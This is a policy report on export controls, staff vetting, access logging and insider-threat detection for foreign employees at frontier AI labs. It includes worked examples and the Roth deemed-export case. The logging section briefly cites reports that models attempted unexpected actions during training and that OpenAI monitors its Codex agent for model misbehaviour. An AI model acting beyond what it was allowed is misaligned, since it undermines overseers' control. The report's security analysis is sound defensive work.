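Training has to include US citizens, because a US engineer at a lab who posts a test transcript in a company-wide channel could release it to hundreds of foreign colleagues at once. Under the sample plan, all employees who deal with foreign nationals receive a copy of the plan and a briefing on what they may not pass on.

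In a self-evaluation, the lab checks whether its practice matches its plan. It might look for people who changed teams but kept their old access, or for employees who have since received green cards and no longer need deemed-export restrictions.

### The proposal for AI labs

A Just Security article published in July 2026, shortly after Commerce withdrew the order against Anthropic, recommends that every frontier lab adopt a technology control plan if its foreign employees might reach controlled information. The lab would vet people according to the harm they could do with their access, as the government already does for its own staff. For most decisions, a person's contacts and conduct would count for more than nationality.

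The proposal has three levels of vetting. Most foreign employees would need only an immigration status check and a screening against government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or test models for dangerous abilities in weapons or hacking would undergo a review of their ties to certain countries. The few who could copy the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most thorough checks, repeated over time.

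The article also proposes that government agencies publish a framework, so that labs no longer have to infer the rules from letters to individual companies. In a memorandum from early June, the president had already told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting. Under the proposal, those agencies would keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and send the lab only a recommendation. The article also suggests that Congress could override the parts of state employment law that make confidential checks difficult.

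The argument rests mainly on experience in other industries, where companies have employed foreign staff under such plans. The article gives no figures on how many leaks the plans have prevented. The comparison is also imperfect, because a chipmaker can list its controlled drawings and recipes in advance and lock them away, while an AI lab cannot list everything its model might produce.

### A worked example

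In this example with invented numbers, a lab has 1,000 technical staff, including 400 foreign persons, 100 of whom are Chinese citizens. The lab sorts staff by the most sensitive thing they can access and applies Just Security's vetting levels.

| Most sensitive access | All staff | Foreign staff | What the plan requires for foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models only | 300 | 120 | Basic check of status and lists |
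| Unreleased models | 550 | 220 | Review of foreign ties; records of use |
| Weapons-related or cyber evaluations | 50 | 20 | Review of foreign ties; records of use; for some, a licence or removal from a task |
| Raw weights | 100 | 40 | The most thorough vetting, repeated over time |

The 120 people who use only released models work without restriction. The 220 who use unreleased models undergo closer screening but keep their access. The 40 who handle raw weights also undergo closer screening, and they keep their access because the Commerce Control List has no entry for the weights. If BIS sent the lab an is-informed letter about its weights, those 40 would immediately need licences, and the lab could use the plan to identify within minutes whose access to remove.

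The 20 foreign evaluators need more careful sorting. Suppose ten of them run cyber tests, which sometimes reveal technology on the Commerce Control List. Seven of the ten come from partner countries and qualify for an existing licence exception. The other three are Chinese citizens and have no comparable exception, so the lab applies to BIS for a licence for each.

The remaining ten run weapons-related tests, which may produce technical data under the ITAR. Exporting such data requires the State Department's approval whatever the destination, unless an exemption applies. If none does, the lab seeks approval for the eight evaluators from countries such as Britain and India. The other two are Chinese citizens. The State Department would refuse their applications as a matter of policy, so the lab moves them to other work.

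The Chinese-born researcher with Canadian citizenship counts as Canadian in the cyber group and can use the exception, but in the weapons group her former Chinese citizenship counts too. A lab that checked only her current passport would wrongly put her among the eight.

In total, 11 people need a licence and two have to leave a task permanently. The 11 must stay away from the controlled work while they wait, so at first 13 of the lab's 20 foreign evaluators cannot do some or all of their jobs. If the government instead barred foreign persons from everything except released models, 280 people would lose access.

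This result assumes that the 220 people who use unreleased models never receive controlled information in ordinary use. Just Security expects that most employees will never need it, but they could still receive some by accident. The Law Reform Institute's tests do not show how often that would happen to, say, a programmer fixing a bug. If it happened regularly, the lab would need licences for many of the 220 or a reliable way to filter the answers they receive.

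The example also casts doubt on Just Security's expectation that most foreign employees will need only a basic check. At this lab, 280 of the 400 need more because so many technical staff use unreleased models. A basic check would be enough for most foreign employees only at a lab that limited access to unreleased models to a small group.

### Why some evaluations may exclude Chinese nationals

In a weapons-related evaluation, unlike in ordinary use, the tester is trying to obtain dangerous information. To find out whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon, she asks it how and reads the answer. If the model can help, she may receive controlled information. A colleague who uses the same model to write code has only potential access to that information, and BIS took the position in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

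A lab cannot always tell beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. The distinction matters greatly for a Chinese national, because BIS may grant a licence for EAR information, while the State Department's policy is to deny one for ITAR information. Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude certain employees from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, but not from the model in general.

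This is much narrower than a ban on access, but it could still weaken the tests. A Lawfare article notes that many leading biosecurity experts are from other countries, such as Canada and Britain. Sharing certain biological information with them in a San Francisco office can require government authorisation, which may take a month or more. Labs are under competitive pressure to complete their evaluations, so they may leave these experts out.

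A lab could try to divide the work so that a foreign scientist designs the questions and a US colleague reads the model's answers. The lab would keep some of the scientist's expertise, but the division would be hard to maintain because the scientist needs to know the answers to write better questions. A research group in Tennessee once tried a similar division.

### United States v. Roth

The case of John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, produced the first conviction for a deemed export, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*. In 2005 the Air Force hired a small Knoxville company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, to develop plasma actuators, which use ionised gas to control the flow of air over a drone's wings. The company gave part of the work to Roth's laboratory. He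 chose two graduate students for it, an American named Truman Bonds and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai.

Daniel Sherman, a founder of the company and Roth's former student, objected to Dai. Sherman and Roth agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company and Dai would work at the university without seeing it, according to Judge Boyce Martin's 2011 appeal court opinion in *United States v. Roth*.

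Neither the court's account of the facts nor the prosecutors' mentions a technology control plan. However, according to *Government's Trial Brief*, by Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, Roth e-mailed the company a project plan in October 2004 that split the work between two students and noted that export controls applied. Mackie, one of the prosecutors, calls this arrangement an "ITAR wall" in a later presentation, *Export Control Laws, Technical Data and Academic Research Projects*, and adds that nobody consulted university officials about it.

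The division between the two students' work lasted about two months. They started in late May 2005, and around July the company, with Roth's consent, told Bonds to start sharing his weekly reports with Dai. Golden (2012), in *Why the Professor Went to Prison*, explains that the division had proved impractical. From then on, Bonds e-mailed Dai every report he wrote. That autumn the company installed purpose-built test equipment in the university laboratory, where Dai used it routinely and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, received a detailed tour. The company had earlier told the Air Force on a form that it did not propose to use any foreign citizens for the research.

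The contract between the company and the university contained a clause on export-controlled data, but the university official who reviewed it missed the problem. Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer, learned of Dai only in May 2006, when Roth asked her to help him replace Dai with Nourgostar. She told Roth that the project was controlled and that he must not take any of it on his coming trip to China. He took a paper copy of one of Dai's reports and more files on a laptop and a thumb drive. While there, he had Dai email a draft paper containing project data to a Chinese professor's account. When Roth came home, customs officers found him carrying the report and a copy of Witherspoon's warning.

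A jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. He received 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Sherman received 14 months, and the company, by then in bankruptcy proceedings, pleaded guilty to ten counts. Prosecutors did not charge the university, which had reported the matter itself.

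The case is weak evidence that technology control plans fail, because nobody seems to have written one. A proper plan might well have helped. A competent contract review would have alerted Witherspoon a year earlier. If the company had stored Bonds's reports in a folder that Dai could not open, someone would have had to request access for him, and a security officer could have refused.

Training under a technology control plan would not have stopped Roth, who knew about the controls from the beginning and told the FBI that the university's policy against discriminating between students "would essentially trump" them. Self-evaluation might not have stopped him either. Under Middle Tennessee State University's *Export Control Policy*, the lead researcher on a restricted project carries out its routine self-assessments. With the same policy at Knoxville, Roth would have been checking his own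 compliance.

An AI lab would also face pressure to share restricted results, because people working on the same problem need each other's results and their managers want the work to go faster. If a lab kept its evaluation results from some of the engineers who build safeguards, those engineers would soon ask for them, with good reason. The lab would need someone outside the project to decide whether to grant access.

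### Classification, cost and honest reporting

To follow the plan, a manager has to know what it covers. Roth argued that his research was not yet military because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft. The court disagreed because the project's final goal was a military drone and the controls applied at every stage. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it treated early work on a defence contract as ordinary research because the model was not yet part of a weapon.

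A lab whose model is not on the Commerce Control List could still need a licence for a particular project. Georgetown University's CSET points to the "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for unlisted technology when its use involves missiles or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Some organisations reject foreign applicants rather than manage these controls. At the University of Notre Dame's flow physics centre, where six of eight projects were under export controls in 2012, the director told Golden that he turned down applicants from the Middle East because getting approval for them, or keeping them to basic research, was "just too difficult". A plan meant to let organisations employ foreign researchers can therefore discourage hiring them if running it is harder than hiring someone else. A large AI lab has more money for compliance than a university centre, and perhaps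 more reason to compete for a particular researcher.

The government also relies heavily on what organisations report about themselves. A company with a deemed-export licence must tell BIS every year whether the employee's immigration or job status has changed. In its 2024 guidelines, BIS complains that companies often report no change when the person's documents have expired. This is probably carelessness, not deceit. But it is much harder to check whether a researcher has seen an answer she should not have seen than to check the date on a visa.

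The Commerce Department's inspector general warned in a March 2004 report that deemed-export controls "may not stop" transfers of sensitive technology to foreign nationals. The Bureau of Industry and Security later responded to some of the report's recommendations in a notice that did not change the regulations.

Labs have a reason to report violations honestly. Golden writes that the government usually only warns universities that disclose a violation, and the University of Tennessee fared far better than the company that had gone along with Roth. But this leniency rewards labs only for disclosing the violations they find, and a lab that keeps few records will find few. An outside auditor would therefore test a lab's plan better than the people who run it.

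### Whether any lab has published a plan

No AI lab appears to have published a technology control plan, and Just Security names no lab that has one. The leading labs' policies on foreign staff may still contain many of the same measures, and a lab might have good reasons to keep them private. The University of Oregon's *Technology Control Plans* calls such a plan a "confidential document", and a foreign intelligence service that read a lab's plan would learn which employees could reach the weights.

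AI labs had no agreed model to copy in July 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published that month, lists designing clearance-like systems for AI labs and developing best practices for tiered access to model weights as open projects. The government has not provided a model either. When Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June, it exempted them as a group, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and the published accounts of its letter don't mention sorting them by role.

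## Vetting staff by their ties as well as nationality

A technology control plan can limit the most sensitive work to a few people, but the lab still has to choose them. It can bar people by nationality, or it can vet them by their ties, considering whom they know, who has paid them and how they have behaved. A lab that vets by ties could clear one Chinese citizen and turn down another.

### The substantive-contacts test

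Section 126.18 of the ITAR already contains a test of this kind for foreign companies, governments and international organisations that have US approval to receive unclassified weapons or weapons data and that employ people of other nationalities. If an Indian engineer at a British aerospace firm passes the test, for example, the firm can share the data with him without asking the State Department for separate approval. The test does not cover the staff of US labs. An AI lab in California could copy it for its own screening, but a foreign employee who passed would still need government approval, or an exemption, to see ITAR data.

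The section's text, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, gives the firm two options. It can rely on a security clearance from the host government. Otherwise it must have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen him for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions. These contacts include:

- regular travel to such a country
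- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from there
- a home there, or a salary or other continuing payment from there
- continued allegiance to the country, or other acts that suggest a risk of diversion

Nationality alone does not bar an employee, but if the employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, the firm must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department determines otherwise. Employees whose only nationalities are those of NATO or EU members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland can qualify under another part of the section without screening of their contacts.

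The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), the notice that created the test, says that relatives in a restricted country, or travel there, would not automatically disqualify anyone. Contacts with that country's officials would get closer scrutiny, even if the officials were family. The department evidently meant something narrower than the test's literal wording, which would count a weekly call to a mother in Shanghai as continuing contact with a national of a restricted country.

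The department's guidance, *Implementation Considerations* (2011), treats past or present work for a restricted country's government as generally disqualifying. It leaves most other contacts to the employer's judgement. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* told firms that wanted an official ruling on a doubtful contact to try to settle the matter themselves first, because the test is "a discretionary standard".

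### The government's clearance guidelines

The US government uses a fuller set of criteria, Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), to vet anyone who needs a security clearance or a sensitive government post. The directive took effect in June 2017, and the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints its 13 guidelines. Two concern foreign influence and foreign preference, and others cover matters such as debt, drinking and criminal conduct.

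Under each guideline, an adjudicator looks for facts that raise a concern and then for facts that reduce it. The concern about foreign influence is that someone might have divided loyalties or that a foreign government could pressure her. A close relative abroad can raise this concern, while infrequent contact with that relative or a long-settled life in the United States reduces it. The adjudicator also considers whether the relative's country has a record of seeking secrets from US citizens, so a brother in Beijing raises more concern than a brother in Toronto.

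The adjudicator then makes an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person. RAND takes this to mean that no single issue automatically disqualifies anyone, although the directive allows refusal on a single criterion.

A lab could not adopt SEAD-4 unchanged for foreign staff. The directive requires people who are "unquestionably loyal to the United States", a standard that doesn't suit citizens of other countries. The lab would do better to assess whether they will keep its secrets. Adjudicators must also resolve any doubt in favour of national security. There will almost always be some doubt about a researcher whose parents live in China, so a lab that followed this rule strictly would come close to barring people by nationality.

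SEAD-4's definition of a sensitive position is more useful to a lab because it depends on the damage the holder could do to national security, whether or not she sees anything classified. The government grades posts by potential damage and investigates the people in the highest-graded posts most thoroughly. Just Security proposes three levels of vetting for labs, of which only the top one would use the SEAD-4 factors, a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

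Continuous vetting means checking people against criminal, financial and public records throughout their employment, instead of waiting years for the next full review. It partly answers the objection that a foreign government may start pressuring someone after she is hired. The checks would probably reveal an arrest or a sudden debt, but a police visit to her parents in China would not appear in any American database, so the lab would depend on her to report it. Under the State Department's sample non-disclosure agreement, employees promise to report anyone who asks them for controlled data without authority.

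The eleven senators who wanted Chinese citizens out of the national laboratories also doubted that the government could vet so many people. AI may have made that less of a problem by speeding up background checks, though faster checks are not necessarily more accurate. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency uses AI to make small decisions in a check and then passes them up to a human.

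### An invented case

Suppose the Chinese-born researcher with Canadian citizenship applies to join the team that handles raw weights. She completes the lab's questionnaire, and four of her answers need attention.

| What she discloses | Why it counts | What the reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| She phones her parents in Nanjing every week. Her father has a pension from a state-owned railway company. | Continuing contact with Chinese nationals | Whether officials could use the pension, or her parents' safety, to put pressure on her |
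| A Chinese government scholarship paid for two years of her doctorate and ended six years ago. | Past payment from a restricted country's government | Whether it came with a duty to return or report, and whether that duty has ended |
| She visits China every spring. | Regular travel | Whether she sees only family or also former colleagues in AI |
| She owns half of her parents' flat. | Property abroad | Whether she would risk her career to keep it |

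On a strict reading of section 126.18, the first answer alone creates a presumption against her. The State Department's sample non-disclosure agreement is even harsher, because the employee must certify that she has never "provided information to" China or any entity that China owns or controls. If she once sent progress reports to the scholarship agency, she could not truthfully sign it. The drafters were presumably thinking of agents and informants, but a cautious compliance officer might apply the words literally.

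Two careful reviewers could both apply the SEAD-4 guidelines correctly and still disagree. One might point out that the scholarship ended long ago, that her father never held a security post and that she disclosed everything. The other might reply that she has lived in the United States only briefly, that her parents are within reach of the Chinese police and that the directive requires doubts to be resolved against her. As a middle course, the lab could let her work on the weights through a system that prevents her from copying them, and review her again each year.

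This vetting relies on the researcher's honesty. *Implementation Considerations* offers a sample questionnaire of 17 questions, the last of which is whether the employee answered the others honestly. A spy can leave out important facts that an honest researcher would disclose, even though the lab might hold them against her. Reviewers can check some answers against public records or with past employers, but a US company has little means of finding an undeclared payment in China.

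### Whether vetting finds spies

Nobody seems to have measured how often vetting by ties goes wrong. EASI Consult (2009), a consultancy working under a US government contract, reviewed the evidence behind the clearance guidelines on foreign ties and found no research on whether a person's foreign relationships predict later security violations. Research on security behaviour in general was so scarce that the consultancy turned to studies of police corruption, workplace aggression and academic cheating. It reviewed the guidelines that preceded SEAD-4, but the Department of Energy describes the two versions as substantively the same.

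The closest evidence comes from a 2008 study by Herbig, which EASI Consult summarise. Among 37 spies caught between 1990 and 2007, 58% had foreign relatives or close friends, although another table in the study gives 41%. By comparison, only 16.9% of a sample of people being considered for a clearance had any foreign-influence issue. Divided loyalties were at least part of the motive for 29 of the 37 spies.

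Foreign ties therefore seem to be more common among spies. But the two percentages measure different things, since a person can have a foreign friend without an adjudicator recording an issue. Herbig's analysis also does not make clear whether the spies had these ties before they received their clearances or formed them later, perhaps through their work.

Even taken at face value, the figures imply many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people apply for sensitive posts and ten of them are spies. A reviewer who flagged everyone with a foreign-influence issue would flag about 16,900 people, including about six of the ten spies. Spies might be ten times as common among applicants to AI labs, because foreign intelligence services have good reason to want those jobs, but the reviewer would still flag about 290 people for every spy flagged.

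A flag for family ties to China would be nearly useless for vetting a lab's Chinese staff, because almost all of them have family there. To distinguish between them, the lab would have to ask more specific questions about a relative's job or the terms of a grant. No published figures show how well those questions work.

Some known spies had passed government vetting. When the State Department proposed the substantive-contacts test, one commenter wanted to keep the old nationality standard and cited the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, engineers who had passed US technology to China. The department replied that all three were naturalised US citizens, whom the new rule would not have affected, and that all three would have failed the contacts test anyway. But it made that judgement after trials had exposed their contacts. Government investigators had earlier examined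 all three engineers' backgrounds and approved them for US security clearances.

The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who sold secrets to Moscow for money, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. A check on his foreign relatives would have helped little, but a closer look at his spending might have exposed him years earlier. His case supports vetting staff against all of SEAD-4, including its guideline on unexplained wealth, rather than checking only their ties.

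Herbig's data are also relevant to the fear that China will reach researchers through their families. About a third of the 37 spies were recruited: eight by foreign intelligence services, four by acquaintances and one by a family member. This is some evidence that relatives are not the usual route, but the family figure excludes any cases in which an intelligence service recruited someone by using a relative as leverage.

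None of this evidence favours a nationality bar over vetting. A bar has a far higher rate of false alarms than vetting, because it turns away every innocent foreigner, and it would have missed Mak, Chung, Gowadia and Ames. The evidence does, however, undermine any plan that gives people unlimited access once they have passed a check.

### Ties and ethnicity

Questions about foreign ties affect some of a lab's staff more than others. Henderson (2019) notes that the foreign-influence guideline particularly affects naturalised citizens and people whose parents immigrated to the United States. An engineer born in Ohio to Chinese parents, for example, may have to disclose grandparents in Fujian and a cousin at a state-owned bank. If reviewers treat every such tie as suspicious, they are in effect screening by ethnicity.

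SEAD-4 forbids discrimination by national origin, but an adjudicator can obey that rule and still refuse Chinese Americans more often than other applicants. A lab could reduce the problem by asking everyone in the same post the same questions, and by making reviewers write down how a particular contact might lead to a leak. It would be enough to write that someone has a brother who buys AI chips for the Chinese army, but not just that they have family in China.

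### Discrimination law and export rules

The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or fire, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The ban protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green card holders. The EAR exclude largely the same people from their definition of "foreign person", so an employer can usually obey both sets of rules.

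Some employers have misread the export rules. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a project because it thought the ITAR required this. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 after the department found that the company had demanded foreign passports from green card holders as part of its export checks. In guidance issued the same year, the department told employers to keep export checks separate from the routine check that a new employee may work in the United States. An AI lab would make the same kind of mistake if it advertised a job with access to model weights as "US citizens only" merely because of the deemed-export rule.

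A researcher on a work visa cannot rely on that ban, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, whatever a worker's immigration status. It makes an exception for jobs covered by a federal security programme, and a lab's voluntary vetting probably does not count as one. A lab that rejected everyone with relatives in China would therefore take a legal risk even if it never asked about nationality.

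### California's law on background reports

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits secret background checks. According to Just Security, an employer who uses an outside investigator's report must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and get the person's written consent. The employer must also give the person the report on request.

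Tom Lyons, speaking for the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan group that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. If the assessment mentions that a former supervisor works with a Chinese intelligence service, a guilty candidate learns what investigators know and can warn the supervisor.

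The law also protects innocent people, because a candidate who sees the report can correct mistakes in it. Many Chinese researchers have the same name in Roman letters, so an investigator could easily attribute one person's military funding to another. The federal override that Just Security suggests would cover only the relevant procedural requirements for defined sensitive AI roles. That would meet Lyons's objection, but Congress would need to replace those requirements with another way to correct errors.

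### Federal help with vetting

Labs already do some vetting on their own. OpenAI introduced "enhanced vetting of staff" as part of a wider security clampdown in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. But a company cannot check a candidate's contacts against classified intelligence.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), from early June, could give labs that kind of help. It ordered the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to help secure the most advanced AI. Under the memorandum, these partnerships "may include" vetting, alongside measures such as shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises, so an agency could carry out the order in full without vetting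 anybody.

The deadline passed on 3 October 2026, and no agency appears to have announced a partnership that includes vetting. Some may exist unannounced, since neither side has much reason to publicise them. The safety accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in late September does not seem to cover staff vetting either. The commitments described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) concern internal controls, audits and board oversight.

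Related work began before the memorandum. Lawfare reports that the annual defence law of late 2025 required the NSA's AI Security Center, which is also the NSA's channel for the new partnerships, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The same law requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework that covers insider threats (Apollo Research, 2025). Such guidance could explain how to run a vetting programme, but a lab would still not know what the government knew about a particular person.

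If the government sent the lab only a recommendation, as Just Security proposes, it would protect its intelligence sources. The lab would probably avoid much of the friction with California's law, because it would never hold the report. A government check would also be the best chance of catching a researcher who had lied on her questionnaire about working for a foreign intelligence service.

The main harm would be to people whom the government wrongly suspects. A clearance applicant in that position gets a written statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing. After one applicant with ties to Afghanistan asked for a hearing, the Department of Defense (2017) granted them access to sensitive information. In another foreign-influence case (Department of Defense, 2018), the applicant chose a decision on the written record and lost. Two cases cannot show that hearings change results, but a lab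 employee with an unexplained negative recommendation might have no chance to answer it.

Officials would also have a reason to be too cautious, because approving a spy could lead to a congressional inquiry, while few people would ever hear about a good researcher they turned down. A lab that saw only a yes or a no could not easily correct for this. Not every lab would want to give the government a say over its staff, either. The Pentagon, one of the agencies that would do the vetting, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk about three months before the memorandum.

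The proposal would be much stronger if employees could appeal to a reviewer with clearance to see the evidence, and if they received an unclassified summary wherever possible. The government could also tie each recommendation to a particular kind of access, so that doubts about letting an employee copy the weights would not stop her from doing the rest of her job. The lab would still make the final decision, and it might have to defend it in court without being able to see the evidence.

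## Access logs and records of model use

After vetting a researcher and giving her an account, a lab can record how she uses it. An ordinary access log shows who opened which file and when, but it would not include controlled information that a model generated for her, so the lab would also have to log her prompts and the model's answers.

### What a lab would record

Suppose the Chinese-born researcher with Canadian citizenship spends a morning on a cyber evaluation. She opens a folder of earlier results, puts 40 questions to an unreleased model and leaves an AI agent testing code while she has lunch.

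When a researcher opens a folder, the log needs to record her account, the time, the files, the device and whether she viewed or copied anything. For each question she asks the model, it needs to record the full prompt and answer, the model version, any documents the model retrieved and whether a safety filter intervened. The version matters because an investigator may want to repeat the question months later, after the lab has changed the model. An AI agent may open hundreds of files in an hour, so the log has to link each of its actions to the researcher who started the agent.

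Tools for this already exist. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) advertises a product that captures employees' prompts to outside chatbots and the replies, and sorts the prompts by topic. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI automatically monitors internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and alerts human responders to problems. However, this monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model, not by the employee.

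Security specialists disagree about how much text to keep. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security standards, advises against recording prompts and answers by default. Its chapter *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection* calls for logging details such as the user, time, model version, length and filter result, plus a "hash" of the input, a short code that can confirm a text but not reproduce it. OWASP also recommends that software mask personal and proprietary information before logging it. These defaults are sensible for an ordinary business, but they would show an export lawyer only that a researcher received a 900-word answer, not whether it described a controlled item.

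A lab could vary the rules with the sensitivity of the work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, proposes grading monitoring, vetting and access controls in this way. The lab might keep the full text of every weapons or cyber evaluation, but only the details of routine coding requests. For staff who handle raw weights, the most useful log entries would show who read or moved the weight files, since copying them requires no prompts.

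Each entry must also be traceable to one person. Shared accounts prevent this, as do automated accounts that several people can use. The lab must be able to look up the person's citizenship, immigration status and licences as they stood on the date of the entry, because an answer that was a deemed export in March may not be one in April if the person received a green card in between. It would be better to keep these facts in a separate personnel system than to show the person's nationality to everyone who reads the log.

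### Who can read the records, and for how long

Neither a researcher nor her manager, who may have approved the access in question, should be able to edit the researcher's log. The usual safeguard is to send entries immediately to a system that another team runs and that accepts additions but no changes. A Defense Department requirement for cloud systems, listed by STIG Viewer (2024), calls for central logging and recommends backing up the records to a different system from the one they describe.

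Reading the log creates its own export problem. If an evaluation produces controlled weapons data, the log contains it too, and a foreign security analyst who opens the entry receives that data just as the evaluator did. The lab would therefore have to choose its reviewers by the same legal tests as its evaluators. It could let most reviewers see only an entry's metadata, require a second person's approval before anyone opens the text, and log the reviewers' own access.

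The EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five years, so that is a natural minimum for records of evaluations that may release controlled information. Thefts can also go unnoticed for a long time. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that an engineer accused of stealing AI secrets from Google had started well over a year before his indictment. Deleting routine prompts after a few months would protect privacy, but a lab that later discovered its coding model had been giving out controlled information could not find out who had received it.

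### Deterrence, detection and evidence

According to Just Security, logging deters misuse, helps detect violations and creates the records a lab needs if it voluntarily reports a violation. Logs are probably much better at providing these records than at stopping a loss.

Logs deter misuse only if staff know that somebody reads them. They may well deter a researcher who is tempted to take a few files to her next job. They are less likely to deter someone who acts under threats to her family, or who expects to be abroad before anyone checks.

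A log cannot prevent a deemed export through a model's answer, because the release is complete when the employee reads it. Only a filter that blocks the answer could prevent it. If logs are processed quickly, an alert can help the lab stop the next such answer, and can sometimes help it interrupt a theft of files that the thief gathers over several days. At Google, whose detection system is described below, most of the delay comes from waiting for logs to arrive and for scheduled batches to run. Limiting how fast anyone can move data out gives a lab more time to respond.

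The records are valuable as evidence even when they arrive late. Suppose a lab finds that an internal model has been answering questions about a controlled radar component. With full logs, it can tell BIS that four foreign employees received such answers, and give their nationalities and the dates. Without them, it can say only that several hundred people had access to the model. The lab can also use the logs to clear an employee who never asked about radar. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that a court filing in the OpenAI case cites the engineer's use of an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel.

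The same records can be evidence against the lab. If they show months of violations that nobody reviewed, the lab will find it hard to argue that it took reasonable care. The lab's lawyers may therefore prefer that it collect fewer records, which is one reason for the government to say which records it expects labs to keep.

### How many flagged people are innocent

No one can read every log entry at a large lab, so software has to select the people whose records deserve a closer look. Even good software will select mostly innocent people.

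Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, one of whom is stealing. Every month a detector examines everyone's records, with a 90% chance of flagging the thief and a 1% chance of flagging each innocent person. On average it flags 30 innocent people (1% of 2,999) and 0.9 thieves, so 97% of those it flags are innocent. The table shows how that share changes with the false-alarm rate.

| Chance of flagging an innocent person | Innocent people flagged per month | Chance of flagging the thief | Innocent share of those flagged |
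|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 90% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 90% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 90% | 25% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter detector will usually also miss more thieves. At the 1% rate, the lab would get about 360 false alarms a year. Many would involve the same people, such as an engineer who works at night or an evaluator whose job includes asking about malware.

The detector is still useful because, in a month when it flags the thief, it cuts the number of people to examine from 3,000 to about 31, which a small team can manage. But a lab that suspended everyone it flagged would mostly punish innocent people. Reviewers would do better to look first for an ordinary explanation, such as a new project or a deadline, and approach the employee only if they find none.

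### Research on detecting insiders

Google has used a detector called Facade since 2018, and it provides the most realistic published test. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system compares who has previously used a document, database table or internal site with whom an employee meets, whose code she reviews and who shares her manager. An employee gets a high score for opening something that people in her position rarely open. Google had too few real cases of theft to learn from, so its engineers trained Facade on ordinary activity and created artificial suspicious cases by matching one employee with files that another had opened.

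Fifteen Google employees then spent two weeks acting as malicious insiders, with instructions to look for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some looked for AI research, including source code and model weights. If analysts had investigated the ten most suspicious people each day, they would have found three or four of the fifteen, assuming they recognised each attacker they investigated. Google has more than 100,000 employees, so ten a day is less than 0.01% of the workforce. The same proportion at the 3,000-person lab would be about one investigation every three days.

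That is a low catch rate for a very small number of false alarms. Google considers the trade worthwhile because Facade is one of several defences, and within weeks of its introduction it had found unsuspected malicious activity. Facade cannot detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work, which is a more serious limitation for an AI lab. The volunteers were searching outside their own areas, which is what the system is designed to detect. A member of the weights team who copies the weights might not stand out. Kantchelian and colleagues say Google relies on other defences for such cases. Facade also ignores the content of files and does not cover AI agents.

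Most academic work uses much easier data. The standard test dataset is CERT, from Carnegie Mellon University, which *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes as synthetic logs of a virtual organisation with 1,000 staff over 17 months. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one popular version has 70 wrongdoers among 1,000 employees, and a larger one has 99 among 2,000. Wrongdoers are therefore about 200 times as common in the popular version as in the worked example above. Even the language-model tests in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), which aim for a realistic mix, use logs in which 1% of entries are threats.

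The CERT data do not look much like real workplace records either. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five security experts to rate samples for realism on a scale of 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, partly because its emails are mostly meaningless strings of words. Logs from a student hacking competition averaged 4.25. ChimeraLog, a new dataset in which AI agents play the staff of three 20-person organisations, averaged 4.20.

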